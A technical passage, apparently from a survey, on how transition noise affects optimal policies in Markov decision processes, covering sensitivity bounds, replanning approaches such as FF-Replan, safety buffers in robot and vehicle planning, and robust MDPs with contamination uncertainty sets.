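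Suppose every jump to −1 or 1 ends slightly too close to 0. The next step takes the state to 0, where either choice costs 1 at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's total cost is about 98, however small the initial error is. Kara and Yüksel also prove that this cannot happen if the transitions and costs vary continuously with the state and action, the set of actions is compact, and the models converge suitably uniformly. The best value under the wrong model then approaches the true one. This continuity is unnecessary when displacements are rare, because the bound γεD/(1 − γ) shrinks to zero with ε regardless of what the nearby states are like.

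### When the best action can change

An action stops being the best only when another action's value exceeds its own. Noise on the next move changes an action's value by at most γεD, and changes in later values add at most γ × γεD/(1 − γ). The total change is therefore at most γεD/(1 − γ), the same limit as for state values. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) also shows that its bounds on state values carry over to action values.

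In the worst case, the best action's value falls by this amount and its closest rival's rises by it. The action therefore cannot change while its action gap exceeds

2γεD/(1 − γ)

Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, proves the general form of this test. If no action value changes by more than some amount, the policy can change only in states whose action gap is at most twice that amount. When action values vary continuously with the state, the gap is zero on the boundary between two regions with different best actions, so small errors change the policy near such boundaries first.

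For this test, D must be computed from the optimal value function. A policy that never leaves the start of the frozen lake has a value of 0 everywhere, so a D computed from that policy's values is also 0 and does not measure how noise affects the routes to the goal.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and D = 0.5, the action gap has to exceed 0.99, which is almost the largest reward available in one step. Many actions fail this test, because an agent can often correct a poor move on the next step while losing little reward. The best action may still stay the same, because noise often shifts the values of all actions in a state by similar amounts. On the road with a shoulder, for instance, the value of every state falls by exactly 0.495.

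When two actions tie, any amount of noise can break the tie. At the start of the frozen lake, "down" and "right" tie without noise because each begins a shortest safe route. The routes share their last three landing squares (10, 14 and 15), so any difference must come from the first three. With γ = 0.9 and a small ε, the exact formula gives an expected loss on those three squares of 0.519ε for the "down" route and 0.506ε for the "right" route. The "right" route passes between two holes at square 6, but square 2 is almost free of risk, which slightly outweighs the danger at square 6.

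A planner that assumes no noise and breaks ties in the order left, down, right, up first chooses "down", which is suboptimal at any small positive noise rate. At a rate of 0.1%, choosing "down" instead of the best action reduces the value by about 0.00001, while the noise reduces the value of either route by about 0.001.

Such near-ties also make the output of learning algorithms unstable, because small random errors in the data lead to different policies on different runs. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a planner that accepts every action whose value is within a tolerance of the best and picks the first of these in a fixed order. A small error can then change the choice only if the gap between some action's value and the best is close to the tolerance. The planner draws the tolerance at random, which makes this unlikely.

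Their algorithm returns, with high probability, a near-optimal policy from a fixed list whose length grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. Existing algorithms can produce exponentially many policies. They also prove that, when the required accuracy and reliability are high enough, every algorithm needs a list at least roughly proportional in length to the product of those three numbers. Accepting near-optimal policies therefore makes the choice of policy more stable but cannot remove all abrupt changes.

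### What the old policy loses

An agent may lose little by keeping its old policy after the best policy changes. The loss is the discounted number of visits to each state in the noisy system, multiplied by how far the old action there falls short of the best one, summed over all states. This shortfall is zero where the curves of the two policies cross, and it grows gradually beyond that point. At the cliff with C = 100, the best route changes at a noise rate of 0.85%, but an agent that keeps to the edge loses only 0.36 at 1%, on a cost of about 12. At 2% it loses 2.7.

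Applying the earlier bound twice limits the loss from keeping the old policy. In the noisy system, the old policy's value is at most γεD/(1 − γ) below its noise-free value, and the best value is at most the same amount above that noise-free value. The loss is therefore at most 2γεD/(1 − γ). With D = 0.5 and the numbers used above, the loss is at most 0.99, on a value of up to 100. This limit holds even if noise changes the best action in every state.

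The published theorems give very different limits. The table lists them for local transition noise, with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1. Subtracting ½ from every reward before applying the theorems halves the limits in the first two rows and doesn't change the ranking of policies.

| Theorems | Assumptions | Change in best value | Loss from using the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
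| Csáji and Monostori | Finitely many states and actions | γε/(1 − γ)² = 99 | 2γ²ε/(1 − γ)³ ≈ 19,600 |
| Kara and Yüksel | Bounded costs | γε/(1 − γ)² = 99 | 2γε/(1 − γ)² = 198 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Bounded, continuous costs; continuous transitions; here D = 0.5 | γεD/(1 − γ) ≈ 0.5 | 2γεD/(1 − γ) ≈ 1 |

Csáji and Monostori improved on an earlier bound that grew with the number of states. They measure model error as twice the total variation distance, which is at most 2ε for local transition noise on a grid of any size. Their bound on the loss is large because the proof multiplies two worst cases, one for the error in the values and one for the policy based on them. They developed the bounds for environments that drift over time and used them to show that methods such as Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed distance of the right values if the drift is bounded.

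Kara and Yüksel's bounds also apply to agents that see the state only through imperfect measurements. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) extends the analysis of this case to errors in the measurement model as well as in the transitions. Zhou and colleagues' bounds are tighter because they include the value function, which indicates how much a displacement matters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both results in the table had appeared in earlier work. They also give a version that takes D from the true system's value function, but its limit on the loss is 1/(1 − γ) times as large, or 99 in this example.

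*Stability Analysis of an Integrated Multistage Stochastic Programming and Markov Decision Process Problem* (2025) bounds how much both the optimal value and the set of optimal solutions can change. It treats the next state as a fixed function of the current state, the action and a random input, and allows any change in the distribution of that input. Local transition noise fits this model if the random input includes the displacement. Earlier work on first-order sensitivity considered only changes of the transition kernel in a given direction.

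A small model error can still cause a large loss if the policy is optimal only from one starting state. In another example by Kara and Yüksel, the state in the model stays just outside a narrow band around 1, so a policy can prescribe an action that costs 3 inside the band and still be optimal from the start. The real system enters the band on the first move and stays there, so the agent incurs a cost of 3 at every step when it could have incurred none. Narrowing the band makes the model error arbitrarily small without reducing the loss. Kara and Yüksel prove that, under the continuity conditions described above, the loss vanishes as the model error does if the policy is optimal from every starting state. This guarantee does not cover a planner that computes good actions only for the states it expects to visit.

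### Traps and the long run

The loss just past a threshold is small only if the agent discounts the future or stops after a limited time. Suppose an agent can settle in one of two places. The first pays 1 per step but leaks into an inescapable trap with probability p per step, and the trap pays nothing. The second is safe and pays 0.9. Their values are

V_risky = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),  V_safe = 0.9/(1 − γ)

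and they are equal at

p = (1 − γ)/(9γ)

| γ | Leak probability at the switch | Risky place at p = 1% | Safe place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23% | 9.2 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 50 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 0.011% | 91 | 900 |

With γ = 0.99, the best choice changes at a p of about 0.0011, which is a noise rate of about 0.45% if the trap is one of four neighbours. Just past the switch, at p = 0.0012, the risky place is worth 89.4 and the safe one 90. At p = 1%, an agent that stays in the risky place loses almost half of the value it could have had.

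If the agent instead maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, any p above zero makes the safe place the better choice. An agent in the risky place eventually falls into the trap, so its long-run average is 0, compared with 0.9 in the safe place. At p = 0, the risky place has an average of 1. The best average therefore drops from 1 to 0.9 as soon as p rises above zero, and an agent that keeps the old policy earns 0.9 less per step in the long run than it would in the safe place.

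The appropriate criterion depends on how long the system will run. At p = 0.000001, a fall happens after a million steps on average, so the risk hardly affects a robot that runs for a thousand. Without discounting, an agent that runs for T steps should switch to the safe place when p exceeds about 0.21/T, or 0.021% for a thousand steps.

Csáji and Monostori prove their theorems only for discounted rewards, but they point out that in any finite problem the policies that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 are also optimal for the long-run average. How close the factor must be depends on the noise. In the trap example, the discount factor γ must exceed 1/(1 + 9p), which is 0.9991 for p = 0.0001 and approaches 1 as the leak shrinks, so no single discount factor gives the long-run answer for all small leaks. Mathematicians call a small change with this kind of abrupt effect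 a singular perturbation, and *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) studies such changes in decision problems.

The jump disappears if the agent can get out of the trap. Suppose someone rescues it with probability q per step and returns it to the risky place. It then spends a fraction q/(p + q) of its time there, which is also its average reward, and the safe place becomes better when p exceeds q/9. If a rescue takes 1,000 steps on average, the best policy switches at a p of about 0.011%. The average rescue time therefore plays the same role for the long-run average as the effective horizon does for discounted rewards.

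Ortner (2025) proves in *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* that, for rewards between 0 and 1, local transition noise changes the average reward of the optimal noise-free policy by at most ε times the diameter. The diameter is the longest expected travel time between any two states under the best policy for that trip. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

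If the agent can also enter the trap on purpose, and no trip takes longer than the rescue, the diameter in the rescue example is 1/q. A displacement into the trap has probability p, so the bound is p/q. For q = 0.001 and p = 0.0001, the bound is 0.1 and the actual loss is 0.091. Ortner gives a two-state example in which the error is of the order of ε times the diameter, so no general bound can avoid this dependence. If the trap is inescapable, the diameter is infinite.

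A large diameter does no harm if a displacement loses little reward. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) therefore uses the bias of a state, which is the total reward above or below the long-run average that a policy collects after starting there. If a policy's average reward is the same from every starting state, noise changes it by at most ε times the difference between the largest and smallest bias. On the road with a shoulder, this difference is 0.5, so 1% noise lowers the average reward by at most 0.005, and the actual drop equals this bound.

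Zhou and colleagues obtain similar results for long-run average costs. One result assumes that the values of nearby states stay similar, with the same constant L, as γ approaches 1. The shoulder meets this condition because it is always worth 0.5 less than the road, but the ravine does not because the difference there is 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit. Another result assumes that every action in every state leads to some common set of states with at least a fixed probability, so the effect of the starting point fades.

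Noise can also change the travel times. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) bounds this change, but its general result requires both kernels to allow the same transitions. A noise-free model of the ravine gives the fall zero probability, so the result does not apply there, even if the real probability is only one in a million.

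## Planning without noise and replanning after each deviation

The simplest response to transition noise is to leave it out of the model. The planner computes the best plan for the nominal model, and the agent takes one action and observes the resulting state. If that state differs from the predicted one, the planner computes a new plan from it. This method, replanning, requires neither the noise rate nor the neighbourhoods.

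Replanning after each deviation works well on open ground. Suppose the goal is ten steps away on a grid without obstacles, and the noise rate is 1%. At least one displacement occurs in 9.6% of attempts, and most displacements make a fixed list of ten moves miss the goal. An agent that replans always reaches it. Each displacement adds at most one step to the remaining distance, so the agent needs at most 10/0.99 ≈ 10.1 steps on average.

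The argument for replanning has three premises: the agent sees every deviation, the planner finds a new plan in time, and every deviation is easy to repair. All three hold on the open grid. Near a cliff, the third premise fails because the agent cannot repair a fall, even though it still sees where it lands.

### Why a replanner stays on the cliff edge

In the cliff example, with a penalty of 100 for a fall, the detour is the better route above a noise rate of about 0.85%. A replanner takes the edge route at any noise rate because each new plan comes from the same noise-free model, in which an agent on the edge row falls only if it chooses to step off.

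A displacement changes the square from which the next plan starts, but not the model. After a push forwards or backwards, the agent is still on the edge row, where the shortest route runs along the edge. After a push up to the second row, going down at once and going down at the end are equally short, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether the agent returns to the edge. Even after a fall, the plan for the next attempt is the same.

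To change its route, the planner would have to count displacements and add them to its model, and it would then be planning with noise. It could do this without many falls, because three of the four possible displacements on the edge row are harmless and equally informative about the noise rate.

A replanner that always breaks ties in the same way follows the policy π that is optimal under the nominal kernel P. Value iteration computes this policy for every state in advance, so replanning is just looking up the landing square in a table. The loss from replanning is therefore the loss from leaving the noise out of the model, which is at most 2γεD/(1 − γ). Replanning does solve the problem in Kara and Yüksel's example, where a policy is optimal only from its starting state, because the planner computes a new optimal plan from each unexpected state.

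### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

In 2004, the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition tested planners on puzzles and transport problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes. Most entrants solved them as Markov decision processes, but the winner, FF-Replan, discarded the probabilities.

FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) converts a planning problem into a deterministic one and passes it to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems. FF-Replan follows FF's plan until it reaches a state that the plan does not include, then calls FF again from that state.

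The competition version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so FF can plan with any of them. In a travel problem, every trip needs a finishing action that rarely succeeds. The competition version assumed that this action always fails, so it found no plan and reached the goal in none of 30 attempts. The later version reached the goal in all 30.

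Two driving problems from 2004, in which the car can get a flat tyre, come close to a controlled test of dead ends. In one, a driver without a spare is stranded, and only one of the two routes has spares along the way. In the other, the driver can call for roadside assistance at a cost. Each version of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts when assistance was available, but in only 7 when it was not. A competing planner succeeded in all 30 attempts at both problems, so FF-Replan could have avoided being stranded by choosing a better route.

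Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version of FF-Replan on the problems of the 2006 competition, which covered nine domains with 15 problems each. By their figures, its success rate averaged 95% over the four domains without dead ends and 62% over the five with them. The official winner, FPG, averaged 58% and 50%, so FF-Replan's lead was 37 percentage points in the domains without dead ends and 12 in those with them.

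The domains with dead ends may also have been easier than they looked. In Exploding Blocksworld, putting down a block can destroy the block or table beneath it. In 2004, the two versions of FF-Replan solved it in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts, and every other planner failed each time. In 2006, the later version succeeded in 52% of attempts, but Yoon and colleagues found that avoiding explosions mattered much less in the new problems. They concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. In a prototype, they simulated each possible first action several times with the real probabilities before continuing with FF-Replan. This clearly improved FF-Replan's results in the 2006 version of the domain.

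Listing every outcome would not help at the cliff. A forward push carries the agent two squares in one move, so a planner that can pick its outcomes would assume five such pushes in a row and expect to reach the goal in five moves along the edge. The list also includes the fall, but the planner has no reason to pick that outcome.

### Which problems defeat replanning

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, called the problems that defeat this approach "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choice of action must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing one action over another, when either action could still lead to the goal.

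The last condition excludes two kinds of dead end. If every action carries the same risk, a planner that knows the risk cannot do better than one that ignores it. If an action can never lead to the goal, even a noise-free planner avoids it.

Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work, but climbing down without the ladder carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A replanner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as safe and chooses it. A replanner that can pick which outcome each action has, and looks for the plan with the fewest actions, also chooses the climb. Neither can recover from a fatal fall by replanning.

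Little and Thiébaux also considered a version that gives each outcome a cost of −log p, where p is its probability. Costs add along a path while probabilities multiply, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to happen exactly as planned. Calling for help has a cost of −log 1 = 0 and a safe climb has a cost of −log 0.6 = 0.51, so the planner chooses to call for help.

At the cliff, however, the method wrongly chooses the edge route over the detour, because it counts a harmless push on the detour the same as a fall. At a noise rate of 1%, the edge route goes exactly as planned with probability 0.99^10 = 0.904, and the detour with probability 0.99^12 = 0.886.

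The conditions concern the chance of reaching the goal, so they can miss problems where recovery is possible but carries a large penalty. In the textbook version of the cliff, the agent can always try again after a fall, so a replanner eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. However, it incurs a larger total penalty than necessary once the noise rate exceeds 0.75%. When the aim is to minimise total penalty, a state must also count as a dead end if recovering from it carries a very large penalty.

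Later work has dealt with dead ends more directly. Robust-FF, which extends FF-Replan and won the 2008 competition, plans in advance for likely deviations. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) points out that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions can fail or resources are limited, and studies planners that maximise the probability of reaching the goal. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) reports planners up to ten times as fast as earlier ones on problems with dead ends.

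Maximising the probability of success can make a planner too cautious, because the number of steps no longer matters. At the cliff, such a planner would take the detour at any positive noise rate. The example has a threshold of 0.85% only because its penalty for a fall is finite and can be weighed against two extra steps.

### Deviations the planner cannot represent

Replanning can also fail when the agent could recover but the planner does not know what went wrong. *REAP* (Swoboda and Geffner, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a particular cylinder from a crowded table. The planner divides the table into 70 square cells, each 4 cm wide, and records which are occupied. If other cylinders block the target, the arm first moves them to free cells.

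The experiments introduced three kinds of error, one at a time. Placement drift added a random position error whenever the arm put down a cylinder. An occupancy error made an empty cell look full or a full cell look empty. In a grasp failure, the gripper failed to pick up the cylinder. When the observed state differed from the expected one, the system could replan once.

| Error | Size or rate | Finished without replanning | Succeeded after replanning |
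|---|---|---|---|
| Placement drift | 2 mm | 85.4% | 54.8% |
| Placement drift | 5 mm | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Placement drift | 10 mm | 52.4% | 6.6% |
| Occupancy error | 1% per cell | 86.8% | 100% |
| Occupancy error | 5% per cell | 80.8% | 100% |
| Grasp failure | 2% per grasp | 89.5% | 100% |
| Grasp failure | 10% per grasp | 75.3% | 91.5% |

The last column counts only the episodes in which the system replanned, and the drift sizes are standard deviations. The figures are for the planner that can backtrack during its search. A version without backtracking degraded similarly.

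The occupancy errors and grasp failures were almost always recoverable. Misreading a cell changes nothing on the table, so the next observation can correct the error. After a failed grasp, the arm can try again. Only one replan was allowed, so a second failure could end the episode, and unlimited replanning might have done even better.

Placement drift is the closest of the three to local transition noise because the cylinder ends up near its intended position, but it affects every placement instead of a small share of them. Replanning handled it worst, which Swoboda and Geffner attribute to the grid. A cylinder that is 5 mm off is still in the right cell, so the planner treats it as centred, and the new plan often fails in the same way as the old one. These deviations were not necessarily dead ends. A planner that used the exact positions might have found another way to grasp or move the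 cylinders, but the experiment did not include one.

### Replanning in time

A moving robot often cannot wait for a new plan as an agent in a board game can. Even with a generous limit of 15 minutes for 30 attempts, the competition version of FF-Replan failed every attempt at two of the nine Blocksworld problems in 2004, mainly because FF took too long. *Towards probabilistic plan management* (Hiatt and Simmons, 2007) describes replanning during execution as requiring too much computation for some large problems. Its system replans only when a conflict in the plan is likely enough to occur, and it limits how far ahead it looks. In simulations this greatly reduced the total time spent replanning.

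*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the delay to about a tenth of a second for a robot arm. An existing neural network, the base policy, controls the arm from camera images. A second network continuously estimates how close the base policy is to completing the task. When the estimated progress falls, a planner tries many short action sequences in a learned world model, which predicts a single next state for each action. The arm carries out the first few actions of the best sequence and then returns to the base policy.

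The planner was tested on ten simulated kitchen tasks, with the arm's starting position changed in all of them and the objects' starting positions changed in most. Each of the 3,000 trials was also run without the planner, using the same starting conditions and random seed, so any difference between the two runs came from the planner's corrections. With the planner, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. It turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures.

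The monitor called the planner in 94% of the trials that would have failed, but the planner rescued only about 45% of them. Some failures were clearly recoverable, such as when the arm reached for the wrong drawer and the planner steered it to the right one. In the trials that the planner didn't rescue, recovery may have been impossible, or the planner may have missed a way to recover. The world model sometimes predicted a successful grasp of a thin wine bottle when the arm actually tipped it over. Replanning with a wrong model can therefore make a recoverable deviation worse.

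Crosby and colleagues then enlarged the starting perturbations by 50%, one type at a time, on four of the tasks, with 100 trials per task and condition:

| Starting conditions | Base policy | With planner | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.2% | 80.9% | 45% |
| Larger change to the arm | 44.5% | 62.5% | 32% |
| Larger change to the objects | 62.5% | 74.0% | 31% |

With the larger change to the arm, the planner raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, more than under the standard conditions. But it prevented a smaller share of the failures, which suggests that larger deviations were harder to repair. In one of the eight combinations of task and perturbation, it lowered the success rate by one percentage point.

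On a real arm that had to open a lunchbox within 30 seconds, the success rate was 40% in 120 trials without the planner and 60% in 50 trials with it. All 16 trials in which the monitor did not call the planner succeeded, compared with 14 of the 34 in which it did. The monitor therefore missed no failures, and the remaining problem was again how to recover from a deviation. A planning cycle took 108 milliseconds, whereas Crosby and colleagues cite about 2 and 20 seconds per correction for two systems that predict video. Even so, the arm carried out 20% fewer control steps within the time limit, and a deviation that takes too long to repair fails the trial just as a dead end does.

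These trials perturb only the starting conditions, so they show that a planner can often recover from one bad start, but not how it handles new displacements during the correction.

### Safety buffers around a planned path

Planning a path that stays some distance from danger can also keep deviations recoverable. At the cliff, suppose a replanner treats the edge row as forbidden except at the start and the goal. It takes the detour, and if noise pushes the agent down to the edge row, the new plan leads straight back up. That move ends in the safe second row, so the agent can fall only on its last step, next to the goal.

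The buffer works only if it is wider than the largest possible displacement, so the planner needs that distance as an input. The planner does not need the frequency of displacements, but it takes two extra steps even when the noise is too rare to justify them.

In *Dynamics-Aware Adaptive Corridors with Feasibility-Perturbed Trust-Region SQP*, Shi (2026) measured how much error such a buffer absorbs when a car parks or manoeuvres near obstacles. The planner guarantees that the whole vehicle stays clear of obstacles along the planned path, as long as the vehicle behaves exactly as modelled. Shi then simulated 219 cases in which the vehicle differed from the model, with buffers of 2, 5 and 10 cm. The experiment tested the buffer without replanning, since a controller only steered the vehicle back towards the original path.

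The table gives the number of cases in which the vehicle hit an obstacle at least once:

| Difference from the model | 2 cm buffer | 5 cm buffer | 10 cm buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position readings off by 5 cm and heading by 0.5° (random) | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Delay of 0.1 s | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheelbase 5% longer | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Steering lag of 0.2 s | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| Actuator limits 20% lower | 32 | 28 | 28 |

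A buffer of 10 cm prevented every collision caused by the random measurement errors and the delay. It lengthened the manoeuvres by only 0.4% in the median case, but by at least 4.2% in the worst tenth. Small errors can quickly use up a narrow buffer. The car's front corners are almost 4 m from its rear axle, so turning the car by only 0.3° shifts them 2 cm.

In these runs, the controller recovered from most deviations and brought the vehicle to the end of its path without a collision. The exception was when the vehicle could not accelerate or steer as strongly as planned. The controller cannot correct a deviation if the plan demands more than the vehicle can do, and a wider buffer hardly reduced the collisions. Planning with 90% of the vehicle's assumed limits cut them from 32 to 12 with the 2 cm buffer, and to 10 with the 10 cm buffer.

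None of Shi's settings moves the vehicle itself to a random nearby position. The random errors affect only its measurements, and most of the other settings are persistent errors, such as a wrong wheelbase. Replanning would remove the deviation accumulated so far, but a new plan based on the same wrong wheelbase would begin to deviate again.

### When replanning is enough

A planner can estimate the cost of replanning before the agent moves. Let J(s) be the noise-free cost of reaching the goal from s, and let s₁ to s_n be the landing states of the planned route. The expected repair cost is approximately

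K = ε × the sum of [(NJ)(s_t) − J(s_t)] over the n landing states

where NJ is the average of J over the neighbourhood. To calculate it, the planner needs a noise-free plan from each neighbour of the route. If there is no plan from some neighbour, that state is a dead end, and the user has to decide what it costs.

A push into the cliff adds 95.5 to the total penalty on average, because the fall carries a penalty of 100 but saves the remaining 4.5 steps. The other three pushes together add one step. The average over the four neighbours is about 24, so with ten landings and a noise rate of 1%, K is 2.4. The edge route then has an expected penalty of 12.4, compared with 12 for the detour, where helpful and harmful pushes cancel out, so replanning along the edge is not enough. At 0.5% noise, the edge route's expected penalty is 11.2, and replanning is enough.

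If the noise rate is unknown, the same numbers can be used to find the rate below which the edge route is better. The detour adds two steps, so the limit is 2/(10 × 24.1) = 0.83%, close to the exact threshold of 0.85%. In general, the planner should compare its route's length plus K with the same total for each safer alternative. The comparison is unnecessary if K is smaller than a loss the user would accept and displacements rarely help.

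The estimate assumes that displacements are independent and that a second one during a repair is unlikely to matter. Where two displacements in a row could lead to disaster, simulating the replanner with noise is safer. The estimate also assumes that the planner can tell a displaced state from the intended one and finish the new plan before the agent has to act. K is the wrong measure for a persistent error, such as a wrong wheelbase or weak actuators, because each new plan contains the same error.

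## Worst-case disturbance within a neighbourhood

The repair cost K averages over the neighbours of each landing state as if all were equally likely. Real disturbances often have a direction. A steady crosswind, for example, may push a robot towards a cliff far more often than away from it. When the direction is unknown, a planner can guard against the worst case by assuming that every displacement ends in the neighbour with the lowest value.

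Suppose the intended state has a value of 10 and its four neighbours have values of 10, 10, 10 and −90. The neighbours' average is −15, so a displacement to a random neighbour loses 25 on average, and a 1% chance of displacement lowers the expected value by 0.25. If every displacement leads to the worst neighbour, it loses 100, and the same 1% chance lowers the expected value by 1.0. When one of n neighbours is bad and the others have the same value as the intended state, the worst-case loss is n times the average loss.

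On the edge row of the cliff example, one neighbour in four is in the cliff. A worst-case planner therefore sets the fall probability per step to the whole noise rate instead of a quarter of it. For a fall penalty of 100, it switches to the detour at a noise rate of 0.21% instead of 0.85%. If displacements are random and occur at a rate of 0.5%, it takes the 12-step detour although the edge route has an expected penalty of 11.2. The detour adds 0.8 to the expected penalty but protects against displacements that might have been biased towards the cliff.

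### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set U of possible kernels. The robust value of a policy is its expected return under the worst of them:

V_rob^π(s) = min over P in U of V^(π,P)(s)

The planner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. If the real kernel is in U, that policy earns at least its robust value.

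The idea dates back to the 1970s, according to Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, credit the robust version of the Bellman equation to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it in the mid-2000s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′)V(s′),  V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

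Here U(s, a) is the set of possible transition rows for action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) does not depend on the landing state, so a penalty incurred on landing must go inside the minimum with the next value, or the adversary can't exploit it.

The equation requires rectangularity, the assumption that the worst row may be chosen separately for every state and action. Grand-Clément explains its role by treating the adversary as a second planner. For a fixed policy, the adversary has its own decision process, in which its actions are the available rows and its rewards are the agent's losses. An ordinary planner can choose its action in one state independently of its actions in other states, and rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom, so value iteration works for both. For general sets, which need not be rectangular, even computing the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard,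 which means no efficient method is known for all cases.

Grand-Clément's notes distinguish sa-rectangular sets, where the rows for different actions are independent, from s-rectangular sets, where only different states are independent. One example shows how much this distinction can matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0. Both states lead back to the start, and the agent doesn't know at first which action is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that tosses a coin every time has an expected return of 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only for its first choice, remembers which state it reached and takes the good action from then on has an expected return of 4.29.

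If the planner makes this set sa-rectangular, the adversary can choose the bad row for both actions, and the robust value of every policy falls to 0. The sa-rectangular set no longer contains the information that one of the actions is good.

### An adversary that can send the agent anywhere

Wang and Zou use a set from robust statistics called R-contamination. The nominal row keeps a share 1 − R of the probability, and the adversary distributes the remaining share R over the states as it likes:

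U(s, a) = { (1 − R)P(· | s, a) + Rq : q is any distribution over all states }

The adversary does the most harm by sending its whole share to the state with the lowest value, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + γR min_u V(u)

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this expression is linear in the nominal row, so a single sampled next state is enough to estimate it. Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning uses this property. Like ordinary Q-learning, it keeps a table of action values and updates one entry after each observed transition, but it mixes the lowest value in the table into every update.

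However, that lowest value is the same number for every state and action. Write c for the last term, γR min_u V(u), at the solution. The equation is then

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + c + γ(1 − R) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the nominal model with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) and a constant c added to every reward. If the process never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ(1 − R)) to the value of every state and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An ordinary planner would therefore compute the robust policy from the nominal model by using the smaller discount factor. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves this equivalence and presents it as a sign that the set has limited applicability. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the worst-case term does not depend on the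 policy.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.891, and the effective horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 9. The planner gives less weight to distant rewards in every state instead of becoming more careful near a cliff.

Terminal states complicate the equivalence because the agent stops collecting c when the episode ends. If the lowest value is 0, c is also 0 and the equivalence holds. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state with this lowest value, and the holes of the frozen lake are another example. If the lowest value is not 0, c acts as a bonus or penalty for each further step and can change the policy.

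Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of 0 or walk 12 steps to a reward of 10, without discounting. Another state ends the episode with a reward of −90. With R = 1%, the robust value is −0.9 for stopping and −1.4 for walking, so the agent stops, even if the dangerous state is a thousand squares from its route. The nominal model with a discount factor of 0.99 gives 0 for stopping and 8.9 for walking.

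At the cliff, the set fails in the opposite direction. The table gives the expected penalty of each route for C = 100 and a disturbance of 1%, with the earlier simplifications:

| Route | Random neighbour | Worst neighbour | Worst state anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge, 10 steps | 12.4 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Detour, 12 steps | 12.0 | 12.1 | 22.7 |

In the last column, the agent can fall from any square, so the detour only gives the adversary two more chances. The planner chooses the edge route at every contamination level.

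In *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2022) recommend R-contamination for systems with random perturbations, attacks and outliers. In their 2021 experiments, robust Q-learning received much more reward than ordinary Q-learning after training on a wrong model. Without terminal states, ordinary Q-learning with the discount factor γ(1 − R) has the same optimal policy as robust Q-learning, so it would be the natural control for such a comparison.

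### An adversary confined to neighbouring states

A gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to the other side of the city. With this example, Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, motivate a smaller set called adjacent R-contamination. They define the neighbouring set of a state as every state that some action can reach from it in one step of the nominal model:

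N(s) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for at least one action a }

The adversary may send its share R only to these states. Hwang and Hong write their equations for costs. For rewards, the robust Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) + γR min_{u in N(s)} V(u)

The last term now varies from state to state. It is low beside a cliff and close to the ordinary value on open ground. If every state can reach every other in one step, N(s) is the whole state space and the set is the same as Wang and Zou's.

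Value iteration with this equation converges because each sweep is a contraction, which means that it brings any two value tables closer together. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. Their averages over the nominal row also differ by at most d. So do their minima over N(s), because the state with the lowest value in one table has a value at most d higher in the other. After one sweep, the action values differ by at most

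γ(1 − R)d + γRd = γd

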